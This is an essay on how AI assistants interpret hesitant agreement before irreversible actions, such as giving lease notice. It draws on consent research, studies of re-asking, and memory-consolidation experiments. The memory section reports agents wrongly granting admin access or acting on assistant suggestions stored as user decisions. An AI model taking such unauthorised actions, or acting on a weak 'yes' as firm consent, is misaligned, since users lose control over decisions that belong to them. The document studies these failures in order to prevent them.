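Kitzinger and Frith criticised courses that taught young women to "just say no" to unwanted sex. They argued that hardly anybody refuses anything that way, and that a refusal can be clear without the word "no". A pause, a compliment, a "maybe later", or a weak or delayed yes is normally enough. They concluded that a man who claims not to have understood such a refusal is pretending not to know conventions he himself uses elsewhere in his life.

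They studied how people refuse by using other researchers' transcripts of ordinary conversations, including Davidson's phone request. They also ran focus groups with 58 female school and university students about refusing sex. Many found a blunt "no" rude or felt foolish saying it, and preferred to plead illness or say they weren't ready yet. One said she would say no "as in 'not now'" instead of ruling it out for good.

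Kitzinger and Frith argued that men understand these refusals, but they couldn't demonstrate it because their focus groups included no men. O'Byrne, Rapley and Hansen (2006), in *'You couldn't say "No", Could you?'*, held two focus groups with young men and found that they readily recognised refusals without the word "no", including very subtle non-verbal ones. *If a girl doesn't say 'no'…*, by the same researchers, analyses how young men use the claim of "not knowing" to excuse rape.

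For developers, this means an assistant shouldn't go ahead just because the user hasn't said "no". A user who answers the proposal to give notice with "maybe next month" or "that's a really helpful plan, thanks" hasn't agreed. If the assistant sent the notice anyway, the lack of an objection would be a poor excuse for the developer.

The claim about weak acceptances is harder to apply. In Davidson's example, the speaker who says "please" may have heard a refusal, as Kitzinger and Frith believe, but people also say "please" when they have heard a weak yes and want a firmer one. Kitzinger and Frith note that conversation analysts don't claim to know what a speaker intends, only how the other person reacts. Their examples are therefore evidence that a listener can take a weak yes as a no, but not that most people who give a weak yes are unwilling. They also knew of no research that used recordings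 of people actually accepting or refusing sex.

Kendrick and Torreira found that most speakers who hedged an acceptance in the phone calls showed some commitment to the plan while changing its terms, and that these acceptances were rarely empty formalities. When Skip asked Joyce whether Sunday would be all right, she answered "yes, as far as I know", then checked with her husband and confirmed the date. Nina agreed to come over on Monday morning but mentioned that she had a lunch that day, so she and Anne settled on one o'clock. Margy, who was less keen, answered Emma's counter-proposal with a "well", a long pause and a grudging "okay", and Emma then asked whether the job had to be done right away.

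For Joyce and Nina, "Does that depend on anything?" would have been a better response to the hedge than treating it as a refusal. Many of these acceptances had a condition, but that is expected, because having one was among the things that made an acceptance count as qualified. The researchers didn't report separately on people who, like the user in the lease case, hedged with a phrase such as "I guess" and gave no reason.

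### What a bare "yeah" leaves out

People can also say yes without really taking part in a decision. Stevanovic (2012), in *Establishing joint decisions in a dyad*, analysed 297 proposals from meetings in which Finnish pastors and cantors planned church services. A proposal became a joint decision when the person who received it:

- showed that they knew what it was about (access);
- expressed a favourable view of it (agreement); and
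- committed to acting on it (commitment).

In one meeting, a cantor suggested replacing the organ prelude with a choir song. The pastor said "yea" twice and wrote the title down, but the cantor then asked whether she knew the song and spent some time explaining where it came from. In another, a cantor proposed dropping the closing hymn to keep the service short. The pastor went along and deleted the hymn from her list, but she never said whether she thought it was a good idea, and the cantor kept giving reasons for it. Stevanovic calls the outcome a unilateral decision when someone accepts a proposal without showing that they know what it involves (access) or that they think it is a good idea (agreement), because the decision then belongs to the person who proposed it.

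People can also praise a proposal without agreeing to it. A pastor praised a proposed hymn as well known and not sung too often, but never suggested using it, and the conversation moved on without a decision. Similarly, a user who says that the new flat looks lovely has not given the assistant permission to end the old lease.

"I guess so, yeah" expresses some commitment, but it doesn't show that the user knows the notice period or likes the date. The assistant can give the user access to the key facts by including them in its proposal, but agreement has to come from the user. If the assistant gives reasons, they may only produce another "yeah", as the cantor's reasons did.

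Still, a joint decision requires more than consent does. The pastor who deleted the closing hymn clearly allowed the cantor to leave it out, whatever she thought of the idea. A bare "yeah" is more worrying in the lease case because the decision is the user's alone. Stevanovic distinguishes proposals, which people decide on together, from advice, where the person who receives it makes the final decision. The pastor and the cantor were both responsible for the service, but only the user is giving up a home. If the user merely goes along with the plan, the assistant has in effect made the decision for them.

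For small steps, "yeah" can be enough. Clark (2006), in *Social Actions, Social Commitments*, describes two people putting together a TV stand. Ann asks whether they should put in a crosspiece, Burton says "yeah", and Clark counts this as an agreement. Both can presumably see the crosspiece and take it out if it doesn't fit.

### Other reasons to hedge or hesitate

Hedges soften refusals as well as acceptances. In one of the phone calls, Anne turned down an offer of last-minute help with "no, I don't think so". Brown and Levinson, in *Politeness* (1987), describe hedging as one way speakers avoid imposing on others. A user might type "I guess so" only to avoid sounding like they are giving orders.

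People may also hesitate when they accept a favour. Kendrick and Torreira discuss a call in which Leslie offers Joy some frozen fruit in return for a good turn, and Joy refuses it outright. They suggest that accepting could have made Joy's kindness look selfish. Someone who accepts such an offer has a similar reason to sound reluctant, even if they want the fruit. It is unclear whether users feel this way towards software.

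People can also say "I guess" out of habit. Thompson and Mulac (1991) argued that "I think" and "I guess" have become set expressions that work much like the adverb "maybe". Some people attach them to opinions they hold quite firmly. A user who writes English as a second language may not realise how lukewarm "I guess" sounds.

Delays have other causes too. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) report in *Revealed strength of preference* that people often choose faster when they prefer one option more strongly. A slow yes may therefore come from someone who has little preference either way and would have been just as slow to say no. Bögels and colleagues also report that people take longer to answer factual questions when they aren't confident of the answer.

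Averages can also hide differences between speakers. In a study of ten languages that Bögels and colleagues cite, people confirmed something faster than they denied it, but the difference was statistically significant in only seven. An earlier experiment on silence and willingness gave similar results with American, Italian and Japanese listeners. That is fairly good evidence that people in different places take long pauses as a sign of unwillingness, but an assistant can't learn from it how often a particular user says "I guess".

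### What typing removes

Most of this research depends on sound. Kitzinger and Frith write that some of the field's most robust findings would be impossible without careful transcription of pauses, intonation and volume. Margy's "okay" sounded begrudging because of its low, flat pitch, but in a chat window it would look like any other "okay".

Stevanovic (2021) examined 35 cases from planning meetings between church officials in which someone responded to a proposal with a positive assessment containing the Finnish word for "quite". The words alone did not show whether the pair had made a decision. Joint decisions came with synchronous body movements, which a typed reply can't show.

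An assistant may see when a message arrived, but a 40-second gap in a chat is much weaker evidence of reluctance than a one-second gap on the phone. The user could be rereading the proposal, looking for a document or answering the door. A voice assistant could detect pauses and tone, but it would have to allow for its own delays and for people who speak differently to machines than to friends.

A typed "I guess" can be better evidence of how willing someone is than a spoken one. A speaker may say it while working out what to say next, but someone typing can delete it before sending, so leaving it in may be more deliberate. It may equally be how they always write, which the assistant can find out only by looking at more of their messages.

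### How far a hedge should change the estimate

Suppose that 10 percent of users who say yes to a certain kind of proposal are actually unwilling, and that 60 percent of the unwilling users hedge, compared with 20 percent of the willing ones. Out of 1,000 users, the numbers would be:

| | Hedge | Don't hedge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Willing | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

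Of the 240 users who hedge, 60 are unwilling, so a hedge raises the chance of unwillingness from 10 to 25 percent, but three out of four still want to go ahead. A plain yes lowers the chance to about 5 percent. An assistant that checks only hedged answers would miss 40 of the 100 unwilling users, because they don't hedge.

This is an example of Bayes' rule, which can be written with odds:

**odds after the hedge = odds before × (share of unwilling users who hedge ÷ share of willing users who hedge)**

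Here there is one unwilling user for every nine willing ones, and unwilling users hedge three times as often. Among users who hedge, the odds are therefore 3 to 9, or one unwilling user for every three willing ones.

How much a hedge reveals depends on the ratio between how often the user hedges when unwilling and how often they hedge when willing, not on how hesitant the words sound. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and the chance that the user is unwilling stays at 10 percent. If a user always hedges when unwilling but also hedges 90 percent of the time when willing, a hedge raises that chance only to 11 percent. If a user hedges 60 percent of the time when unwilling but only 2 percent of the time when willing, a hedge raises it to 77 percent. Under the earlier formula for when to ask, the assistant could therefore be justified in ignoring an "I guess so" from the second user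 but asking the third about even a fairly small booking.

Kendrick and Torreira found that 29 percent of refusals in the phone calls began with "well", compared with 5 percent of acceptances. A response that began with "well" had a 78 percent chance of being a refusal. The chance was 67 percent for responses with "um" and 21 percent for those with no "well", "um" or audible breath.

But people refused in 37 percent of those calls. If they had refused in only 10 percent and used "well" in the same way, the chance of a refusal after "well" would have been about 40 percent. An assistant can't simply apply the 78 percent figure, especially since "well" helped predict whether the speaker was about to refuse, and the user in the lease case has already said yes.

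A developer could estimate how much more likely users are to back out after a hedged agreement than after a plain yes by asking a random sample of both groups to confirm and comparing the share of each that backs out. Confirming only the hedged answers would show how many hesitant users change their minds, but not whether they do so more often than other users. The question itself might also cause some users to back out, so the estimate would be too high if hesitant users are easier to unsettle.

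### Whether wording predicts action

Psychologists have found that the strength of people's wording can predict what they do later. Amrhein and colleagues (2003) rated what 84 drug users said in motivational interviews, in which a counsellor helps clients talk through their own reasons for changing a habit. Clients who expressed stronger commitment to change tended to spend more days free of drugs afterwards. The strength with which they expressed desire, ability, need and reasons to change predicted the strength of their commitment, and so was linked less directly to the outcome. By that standard, a user's "yes, send it on the 30th" would be better evidence of willingness than "I'd love to get out of this flat".

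People also sometimes agree to something and then don't do it. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) mentions online conversations about charity in which some people agreed to donate and then gave less or nothing. It also cites research on a high-stakes game show, where contestants who made conditional or implicit statements cooperated less than those who made explicit, unconditional ones.

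In these cases, people who agreed half-heartedly still had to act themselves. The donors could decide not to pay. But an assistant can send the notice after a half-hearted yes, so the user has no later chance to show reluctance unless the assistant provides one.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well language models judge what people say they will do. Forty-two students in China each played six rounds of a game with each of five AI agents. In every round, the student could chat with the agent before both chose whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, each got 2 points. If only one cooperated, the defector got 3 points and the cooperator got none. If both defected, neither scored. The researchers then had eight other language models predict the students' choices from their earlier choices, the conversations or both.

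The models gave too much weight to what the students said. Reading the current conversation raised their accuracy from 76 to 95 percent in rounds where students did as they had said, but lowered it from 65 to 17 percent in rounds where they didn't. The most striking errors came when a student announced a choice they hadn't yet made in that game. The models put the chance of the student making that choice at 13 percent without the conversation and 69 percent after reading it. The students kept their word 40 percent of the time, so the models were right to raise their estimate but raised it far too much.

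That 40 percent comes from only 53 rounds played by 20 students, and the researchers' margin of error runs from 25 to 58 percent. More importantly, the students had a reason to mislead the agent, because they scored highest by promising to cooperate and then defecting. A user who wants help with a move gains nothing by tricking the assistant into sending a notice. The researchers also didn't compare hedged statements with firm ones. So the result can't be used to estimate how many users mean "I guess so", but it is a good reason not to rely on a model's confidence that they do.

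Zhang and colleagues tried a remedy that is easier to carry over to an assistant. When they gave the models a list of what each student had said and then done in earlier rounds, the prediction for announcements that broke with earlier choices fell from 69 to 40 percent, which matched the students' behaviour. An assistant could compare a hesitant yes with what the user has said and done before. If the user has said "I guess so" to a dozen bookings and kept them all, the hedge is probably a habit. If they have spent weeks saying they want to stay in their flat and now answer "I guess so, yeah" to giving notice, the assistant has a much better reason to check, and it would have nearly as good a reason if they had typed a plain "yes".

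## What happens to people who are asked again

The formula for when to ask counted a short question about the lease as one unit of nuisance. That may be too low if the question also changes how people feel about a decision they have already made. Nobody seems to have tested this by having an AI assistant reopen hesitant agreements at random. But researchers have studied a career agent that repeated its questions, doctors who pressed reluctant patients, and people who knew they could still change their minds.

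### An agent that repeated its questions

In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal and colleagues examined the conversations from a randomised trial of career reflection. Over four days, young adults chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a way around it, planned three steps and imagined their future selves. Some did this by talking to an agent built on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, while the others answered nearly the same questions in a survey. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which used a national sample, people who had talked to the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them.

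To find out why, Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 turns, using language models that they had checked against two human coders. One code marked decision demands, such as when the agent asked which of several paths fit best. Participants in the larger study answered 1,145 of these. In about 175 cases (15.3 percent), the participant combined the options or said they didn't know instead of making a decision. The agent then almost always asked again.

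In one exchange, the agent asked whether reaching out for advice or applying widely would be the better way to find a higher-paid job. The participant wanted to do both. The agent praised that idea, then asked which one the participant would realistically try first. The participant hedged, saying "I guess reaching out first, maybe next week."

Just over half of these second requests (55 percent) ended in a commitment, and one in nine ended with the participant describing obstacles or frustration. Coders rated how certain each commitment sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. Commitments made after a second request averaged 3.82, about half a point below the others. The second request may not explain all of this gap, because people who couldn't choose the first time would probably have sounded unsure whatever the agent did next. Nepal and colleagues write that asking again produced weaker commitments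 than waiting, but the agent waited so rarely that the transcripts contain few cases for comparison.

More troublingly, participants who received one standard deviation more decision demands than average over the four days reported about a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt about their plans at the end (β = .25). This estimate allows for age, gender and how doubtful they were at the start. The link held when the researchers also allowed for time spent on the task and the number of messages written. The coefficient fell to .13 when they left out the planning day, which had the most demands.

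### Did the questions cause the doubt?

The agent didn't assign its demands at random. Suppose 50 participants know what they want and 50 don't. The agent makes ten demands of everyone, but repeats three of them for the undecided. If the undecided end up more doubtful simply because they started out undecided, people who received 13 demands will report more doubt than people who received ten, even if the demands made nobody more doubtful.

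Allowing for doubt at the start removes some of this problem, but not the part caused by doubts people discovered while thinking about their careers. The researchers say that pressure to decide is their best-supported explanation, but that they haven't proved it.

The count of repeated demands doesn't help settle the matter. Doubt was linked to the total number of decision demands, most of which were first requests. Its link to repeated demands alone was weaker and not statistically significant (β = .12). Repeated demands should have shown the strongest link if being asked again did the harm, but also if indecision explained everything, since indecision prompted the repeats. Participants averaged fewer than two repeats each, which may have been too few to show a link.

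Other results also call for caution:

- The link between demands and doubt was the only one of 32 such tests to survive correction for multiple testing, and it rests on 107 people.
- In the smaller study, with 51 people, the link pointed the same way but wasn't significant (β = .10). That agent made fewer than half as many demands per person.
- Nothing the agent did predicted how the 89 people who completed the one-month follow-up felt by then.
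- The number of demands on a given day didn't predict how people felt that evening.
- The researchers had predicted in advance that people who faced more demands would keep more career options open and feel more torn by other people's advice. Neither prediction came true.

The doubt may have faded within a month, or the follow-up may have been too small to detect it. Either way, the study is a reason to suspect that repeatedly asking people to decide harms them, but it is weak evidence of how much.

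Presenting the same decisions to people in a survey form did not have the same result. Nepal and colleagues suggest that people can give a vague answer on a form and move on, whereas they treat a chat agent as someone waiting for a reply. If so, an assistant could do less harm by listing an open choice in a written summary than by ending its message with a question.

### A non-answer and a hesitant yes

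The agent in the trial asked again when people hadn't decided. A user who types "I guess so, yeah" has given an answer, though a weak one. In the coding scheme, a weak answer is different from no decision. Its example of a middling commitment, rated 3 out of 5, is "I guess accounting, if the classes go okay." By that standard, the user in the lease case has made a commitment, and the agent might well have moved on without asking again.

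When a user says "I guess so", the assistant may already have the decision that it would still need after "I don't know". The trial can't show whether asking again does more or less harm after "I guess so" than after "I don't know". It could do more, because it implies that the first answer wasn't good enough, or less, because the user only has to repeat what they said.

Nepal and colleagues recommend that an agent ask for each decision once and accept a mixture of options, "I'm not sure" or a wish to decide later as an answer. They also advise against praising an option while asking someone to choose it, which the agent they studied did in 45 percent of its demands. Both rules suit career reflection, where the decision can usually wait, but waiting has consequences with a lease. If a user says "not sure" when asked about the notice, the assistant can accept that and explain that it won't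 send anything and that another month's rent may fall due after the 30th. The user then knows what happens by default and doesn't have to answer again.

### Doctors who pressed their patients

Albury, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *What happens when patients say “no” to offers of referral*, studied a more forceful way of asking again. In a UK trial, family doctors offered patients with obesity a free place on a 12-week weight-loss programme. The researchers analysed 226 recorded conversations, and in 26 the patient first responded with an explicit refusal. In 12 of these, the doctor replied with more information about the benefits of losing weight. In 11, the doctor accepted the refusal and ended the conversation. One doctor handled the other three differently.

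None of the patients whom doctors tried to persuade changed their minds. One man said "not really" and then "no", and the doctor asked whether he had thought about his health. The man explained that several knee operations had ruled out serious exercise. The doctor cited evidence that the programme worked, and the man said the subject made him angry.

Another man insisted that he could lose weight on his own. When his doctor brought up his blood pressure and proposed weighing him in a month, he answered "that's fine" several times. Albury and colleagues interpreted these clipped replies as passive resistance. He also said "Good" when the doctor told him she was switching off the recorder.

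An assistant that presses a user may collect exactly this kind of agreement, without the tone of voice that gave the patient away.

Asking more than once didn't always annoy patients. One doctor asked a patient who had refused whether the answer would be the same if the programme were free, checked once more, and then said that was fine. The patient showed no annoyance. Another doctor told a patient that her refusal was "fair enough" and then suggested that she come back in a month to look at her weight again. She readily agreed to much the same appointment that the man with high blood pressure had accepted grudgingly. Being asked again or offered a later appointment seems to have annoyed people less than having a doctor treat their answer as a mistake.

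That impression comes from a handful of conversations, and the doctors chose which patients to press. Weight is also a more sensitive subject than a moving date. Most importantly, these patients had refused, and their doctors were trying to turn a no into a yes. An assistant that reopens a hesitant yes risks talking the user out of it.

Pressing people can change their answers in other settings. Albury and colleagues contrast their findings with work by Opel and colleagues on parents who resisted having their children vaccinated. When doctors persisted, around half of these parents agreed. This effect is useful to a doctor with strong evidence for a vaccine, but less so to an assistant that asks again to learn what the user wants, because the second answer may partly reflect being asked again.

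### A question that brings a new fact

In *Hey Genie, You Got Me Thinking about My Menu Choices!* (2024), Dubiel, Leiva and colleagues had 30 people order three-course meals from a voice assistant called Food Genie. A researcher secretly chose its recorded replies. Everyone placed three orders:

| Order | What the assistant did |
|---|---|
| No feedback | Asked at the end whether the person wanted to update any choices |
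| Unsolicited feedback | Said straight after a choice that it was high in cholesterol, and asked whether the person wanted to reconsider |
| Solicited feedback | Offered feedback at the end and, if the person accepted, said that a dish was high in salt and asked whether they wanted to reconsider |

People listened to the menu again significantly more often with either kind of feedback than without. They also took longer to answer after unsolicited feedback. It is less clear whether they changed their orders, because the paper reports more reconsideration with feedback but later says that people's curiosity didn't lead them to change their selections.

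The order without feedback is most useful for the lease case because it, too, ended by inviting people to change their minds. People relistened less after the invitation alone than after an invitation that came with a fact about the food. So just asking "Do you want to change anything?" may do little to make people think again, while a relevant fact does. That favours an assistant that brings up the notice again when the new flat is delayed over one that only checks how the user feels.

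Everyone placed the order without feedback before the one with feedback, so they may have listened again later because they were growing used to the system or the experiment. Dubiel and colleagues checked whether the sequence mattered and found no effect, but they couldn't fully rule one out because the sequence was the same for everyone.

People rated the assistant's behaviour as one point less appropriate on an 11-point scale when it gave unsolicited feedback. In interviews, 24 of the 30 participants valued the information as good for their well-being, but 11 found the feedback patronising and unwelcome, and some felt judged. One felt guilty for ignoring the assistant's advice. Eleven preferred being asked before they heard the feedback, nine saw no difference, and nobody preferred unsolicited feedback.

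Some participants disliked being asked first because the feedback came only at the end of the order. One compared it to someone trying to change your mind after you have chosen, and two others wanted to hear any feedback immediately. This is another reason to put the notice period in the original proposal, though news that arrives later, such as a delay to the new flat, can't be included.

### Choices that stay open

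The studies so far concern people who were asked or told something. A provisional agreement might also affect a user who is never asked again, because they know the decision is still open.

Gilbert and Ebert tested this in *Decisions and Revisions* (2002) with a photography course at Harvard. Students shot a roll of film, made two prints and gave one of them up. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, while for others the choice was final. Two days later, the researchers emailed the students to ask how much they preferred the print they had kept.

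Students who couldn't swap their print grew fonder of it, relative to the one they gave up, than students who could. Only one student in the experiment swapped. Other students, asked to predict their feelings, expected the option to swap to make no difference.

The students knew about the option before they chose, so those whose choice was final may have chosen more carefully. In a second experiment, Gilbert and Ebert asked students to rank nine art posters and let them take home their third or fourth choice. The students learned only afterwards whether they could exchange it. Within about 15 minutes, students who couldn't exchange their poster had moved it up the ranking by 0.7 places on average. Those who could exchange it ranked it about where they had before.

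The psychologists' explanation is that people find good points in whatever they can't change, but keep looking for faults in a choice while they can still get out of it. Yet when Gilbert and Ebert described the poster study to other people, most said they would rather take part in the version that allowed an exchange.

The second experiment replicated the first with a better design, but both were small. The key comparisons involved 25 and 29 students, and the results only just reached statistical significance (p = .03 and p = .05). When the researchers measured the photographers' feelings again about 11 days after the choice, the difference was about the same size but narrowly missed significance. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is too uncertain to base an assistant's design on.

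Gu, Botti and Faro (2013), in *Turning the Page*, looked for ways to help people stop comparing options. They use "choice closure" to mean the process by which someone comes to see a decision as final. Across four studies, they found that people who had made a difficult choice were more satisfied with it if they then did something that suggested an ending, such as covering the rejected options or turning a page on them, which made the choice feel over without changing the options.

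In a follow-up, *Seeking and Avoiding Choice Closure to Enhance Outcome Satisfaction* (2018), Gu, Botti and Faro concluded that consumers are unlikely to use closure on their own to feel better about a choice they have already made, because they wrongly apply a rule that helps them be happy with future choices. Users may therefore ask an assistant to keep their options open even when they would be happier if it didn't.

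These experiments suggest a drawback to telling users that they can reverse a provisional agreement. On the 10th, the assistant in the lease example tells the user that they can cancel the notice until it goes out. If the effect carries over from posters to homes, that sentence might leave the user a little less happy about moving. The assistant should still include it, because the user can cancel and may need to, but it doesn't have to repeat it in every message about boxes and vans. Once the notice has gone out, the assistant can say so and drop the rejected dates from its summaries.

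Satisfaction is also a poor test of whether someone agreed. A user who typed "I guess so" to be polite might come to like the new flat because they can't go back, but they would still have lost a home they never chose to give up. An assistant that rushed people into irreversible decisions could raise its satisfaction scores while wronging some of its users.

### When people might gain from reopening

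The economist Steven Levitt's findings in *Heads or Tails* (2021) are in tension with the case for closure. On a website, people who were undecided about choices such as quitting a job or ending a relationship tossed a virtual coin more than 20,000 times. They didn't have to follow the result, but those whose toss favored a change were much more likely to make one. Six months later, they were also happier than those whose toss favored leaving things as they were. Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about life-changing decisions.

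Most of these people had already made a decision, in the sense that they had a job or a partner. Treating that decision as settled would have helped them feel content with it, but reopening it seems to have done some of them more good.

Randomising the coin toss makes the comparison fair among the people who took part, but they were unusual because they had found the website, volunteered, and were undecided enough to consider leaving a big decision to chance. Levitt's estimate of how making a change affects happiness comes from the people whose decisions the coin could sway. The results also depend on who answered the follow-up surveys. Someone who quit a job because of the coin and was happy about it might have been more willing to reply than someone who regretted it.

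A user who answers "I guess so, yeah" may be far more decided than they sound. If they are truly torn, Levitt's result gives little support for talking them out of the move, since moving is the change and staying is the cautious option. The result is more relevant to an assistant that asks again and readily accepts "maybe we should wait, then", because some of the people who wait might have been better off moving.

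### Time to change your mind

Consumer law keeps some agreements open for a fixed cooling-off period, during which the buyer can cancel without giving a reason. In the United States, a federal rule gives people three business days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers, whose customers may have said yes just to get the seller to leave. EU law allows 14 days for most things people buy online, where they can't inspect the goods first.

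Few buyers seem to use these rights. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses that had to offer cooling-off periods, and they consistently reported that few customers cancelled (*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, 2014). Sovern concluded that the periods give consumers little benefit. The businesses aren't neutral sources, but it is hard to see why they would all understate cancellations.

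Low use of the right to cancel has several possible explanations. Most buyers may be happy with what they bought. Others may not have read the notice, may have forgotten the deadline, or may have found cancelling too much trouble. Sellers may also behave better because they know customers could cancel, in which case the right is useful even if nobody uses it.

An assistant that gets no reply can't tell these cases apart either, so the one in the earlier example asks for a reply before it sends the notice.

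### Which kind of reopening each study is about

| Study | What people had done | What came next | Nearest case for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career agent | Failed to choose | The same question again | The user answers "I'm not sure" about the notice |
| Weight-loss referrals | Refused | Reasons to accept | The user turns down the proposal |
| Food Genie | Made a choice | A new fact and an invitation to reconsider | The new flat is delayed |
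| Prints and posters | Made a choice | Knowledge that they could or couldn't swap | The assistant mentions that the user can still cancel |
| Coin toss | Couldn't decide | A random instruction | The user is torn and wants someone else to settle it |
| Cooling-off periods | Bought something | A deadline for cancelling | The assistant schedules the notice and waits to hear |

The studies don't include a case where someone agrees hesitantly, saying "I guess so, yeah", and is then simply asked, "Do you still want to move?" The first Food Genie order is the closest case, but those people had made firm choices about dinner.

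Even so, the earlier formula shows how much the gap matters. In its illustrative numbers, a question about the notice was worth 100 units and one about the movers' non-refundable deposit was worth 8. If being asked causes the user 10 units of annoyance and doubt instead of 1, the assistant should stop asking about the deposit but still ask about the notice.

Asking may also put willing users off moving, which the formula leaves out. Suppose this happens to one willing user in 20, and each of them loses 100 units in extra rent. Three out of four hesitant users are willing, so the expected loss is 0.75 × 0.05 × 100, or about 4 units. The first question about the notice is still easily worth asking. A second question, after the user has given a clear answer, was worth only half a unit before counting this risk, which would now add an expected loss of about 5 units.

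## How a hesitant yes is stored between sessions

An assistant that acts on "I guess so, yeah" can return to it in a later session only if it still knows what the user said. The assistant in the lease example stored the replies word for word, but many assistants keep only the short notes that memory consolidation produces.

### How the doubt gets lost

Consolidation starts with an instruction to the language model that writes the notes. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) instructed the model to record durable facts as "short standalone statements" that a later agent can rely on. The software saves the notes, often merging them with older ones on the same subject. When the subject comes up again, it searches the store and adds the matching notes to the model's prompt. The model that reads them doesn't see the original conversation.

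"I guess so, yeah" can't stand alone, so the model writing the note has to work out from the assistant's proposal what "so" means. The note then credits the user with a decision that the assistant worded. In the lease example, it might happen like this:

| Stage | Text | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| The user's reply | "I guess so, yeah" | Nothing |
| A note that stands alone | "User agreed to give notice on the 30th" | The hedge, and who proposed the date |
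| The same note after merging | "User decided to give notice and needs movers" | Any sign that the user was answering a question |

When the user asks about movers on the 19th, the assistant has no record that they hesitated. Its note would be much the same for a user who had longed to leave for years. If the note also omits "as long as the new place is signed by then", the assistant won't know to check whether the new place has been signed.

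### Confident and hedged notes

Kwon tested what agents do with such notes, using an invented employee, Alice, who was allowed only to view a company's files. A message mentioned in passing that she had become an administrator, and an AI agent later had to decide which of her requests to grant. Kwon ran five wordings of the remark through two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, and through a store that keeps messages verbatim. Both products turned all five into plain statements of fact, which the verbatim store never did. One message mentioned the promotion between a remark about a broken coffee machine and a goodbye, and mem0 recorded that "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026."

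These remarks were casual asides without an "I guess" or a "probably", although the paper describes them as hedged, so the result is better evidence that consolidation drops the speaker and the offhand tone than that it drops hedges. Kwon also tested a third product, Zep, with hedged claims about 12 people. Zep turned the claim into a plain fact for 11 of them when the wording was "rumor has it", but for none when it was "probably an admin". How these products handle "I guess so" is unknown.

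Kwon then put notes directly into the prompts of five models, changing only the wording. Alice was still only a viewer, so the agents should have refused these requests:

| Note | Requests wrongly granted, two Claude models | Requests wrongly granted, three other models |
|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% | 81% |
| "Alice is reportedly an admin" | 81% | 68–81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0% | 24–40% |

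Attributing the claim to a user hardly changed the results for four of the five models. By analogy, an assistant would be more likely to check in a later session if the stored note were "User probably wants to give notice" than if it were "According to the user, notice is going out on the 30th".

The scenarios were artificial, and some of the models are now old. More capable models seem to read hedges better. With notes based on hearsay, GPT-4o mini wrongly granted 54 percent of requests and GPT-5.4 only 5 percent. But even a capable model can't account for a hedge the note leaves out.

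### When a suggestion becomes the user's decision

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied whether notes preserve the difference between what a user said and what someone else said. Its benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, contains pairs of conversations with the same claim. In one conversation the user makes the claim, and in the other it comes only from the assistant or a tool's output, such as a search result quoting a third party. Seven models wrote notes under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems.

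In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one note gave a claim more authority than its source allowed, for example by recording a third party's report as a fact about the user. The other combination avoided this only because it stored none of the claims that the user hadn't made. The problem was less frequent than the figure of 48 suggests, because on average the models gave too much authority to 17.8 percent of such claims, stored 8.2 percent with their source intact and left out the rest.

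One category, "assistant suggestion to user decision", is close to the lease case. The assistant proposes a lasting choice, and the user neither accepts it nor repeats it. The models stored the suggestion in 671 of 2,450 such cases, and in 318 of those 671 (47.4 percent) they recorded it as the user's own decision. The share might well be higher after a hesitant yes, since there are more grounds for recording a decision, but Zhan and colleagues didn't test this.

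Agents also received notes from this category that presented the suggestion as the user's decision, and they acted on 68.0 percent of them, more than in any other category. Rewording the notes to say that the assistant had made the suggestion reduced this only to 62.6 percent. Adding a label that stated how far the agent could rely on the note reduced it to 17.7 percent, even when the wording still hid that the suggestion came from the assistant.

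Each note received one of three labels: "Authorized" for what the user said or endorsed, "Attested" for what the assistant said, and "Unendorsed" for what came from a tool. In a test of the whole process, from the conversation to the final action, a model identified the source of each note and the software attached the matching label. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9 percent of 350 cases to 0.0 percent, while agents completed about 40 percent of the authorised tasks with or without labels. For assistant suggestions, unauthorised actions fell from 5 in 50 to none. Because all 350 cases came from 50 original conversations, the true rate with labels could still be as high as about 7 percent, within the researchers' margin of error.

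None of these labels suits "I guess so, yeah". "Authorized" would leave out the hesitation, and "Attested" would leave out the fact that the user accepted the proposal at all. A developer could add a label for hesitant agreement, under which the assistant may take only steps the user can undo.

### Losing "for now"

People can also use grammar to show that something is temporary. "I am working at Corvida" (an invented company) sounds more temporary than "I work at Corvida". *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin et al., 2026) compares pairs of statements like these. In 210 of the 381 pairs in its benchmark, LAPSE, the model writing the note changed the temporary statement to the form "The user works at Corvida" and left the other as it was, and it never did the reverse.

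The researchers point out that people usually write notes in the simple present, which could produce the same pattern. But that habit wouldn't explain why mem0 also removed "for now" from 91 of 128 notes and "at the moment" from 104. A user might well answer the lease proposal with "fine for now", and mem0 could remove "for now" in the same way.

In another test, models read a dated note and either used it to complete a request or asked the user to confirm it first. When the notes were eight months old, GLM-5.2 acted without asking on 64 percent of those that said "works" and 40 percent of those that said "is working". For Kimi K2.6, the figures were 58 percent and 66 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 asked about every note at least a month old, and Gemma 4 31B never asked. A developer can't assume that preserving wording like "is working" will make an assistant more careful. The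 study didn't measure how often acting without asking led to a mistake.

### Keeping the user's words

The most direct remedy is to store the user's exact words. Panthi and colleagues had a model store 120 facts both as free text and as records with four fields: the user's words, a short version of the fact, its grammatical form and the date. The free text lost the temporary form in 99 cases, while every record kept the user's words. With free text, GLM-5.2 acted on only the permanent-sounding fact in 23 pairs and on only the temporary one in 19, so the user's phrasing made little difference. With the records, those counts were 113 and 18.

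Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a memory system in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*. It stores verbatim passages separately from the claims a model draws from them, and every claim must point to a passage that supports it. The system answered questions about long conversations better than the alternatives they tried, but they didn't test it on permissions. In the lease example, it would let the assistant in a later session trace "User agreed to give notice" back to the four words it was based on.

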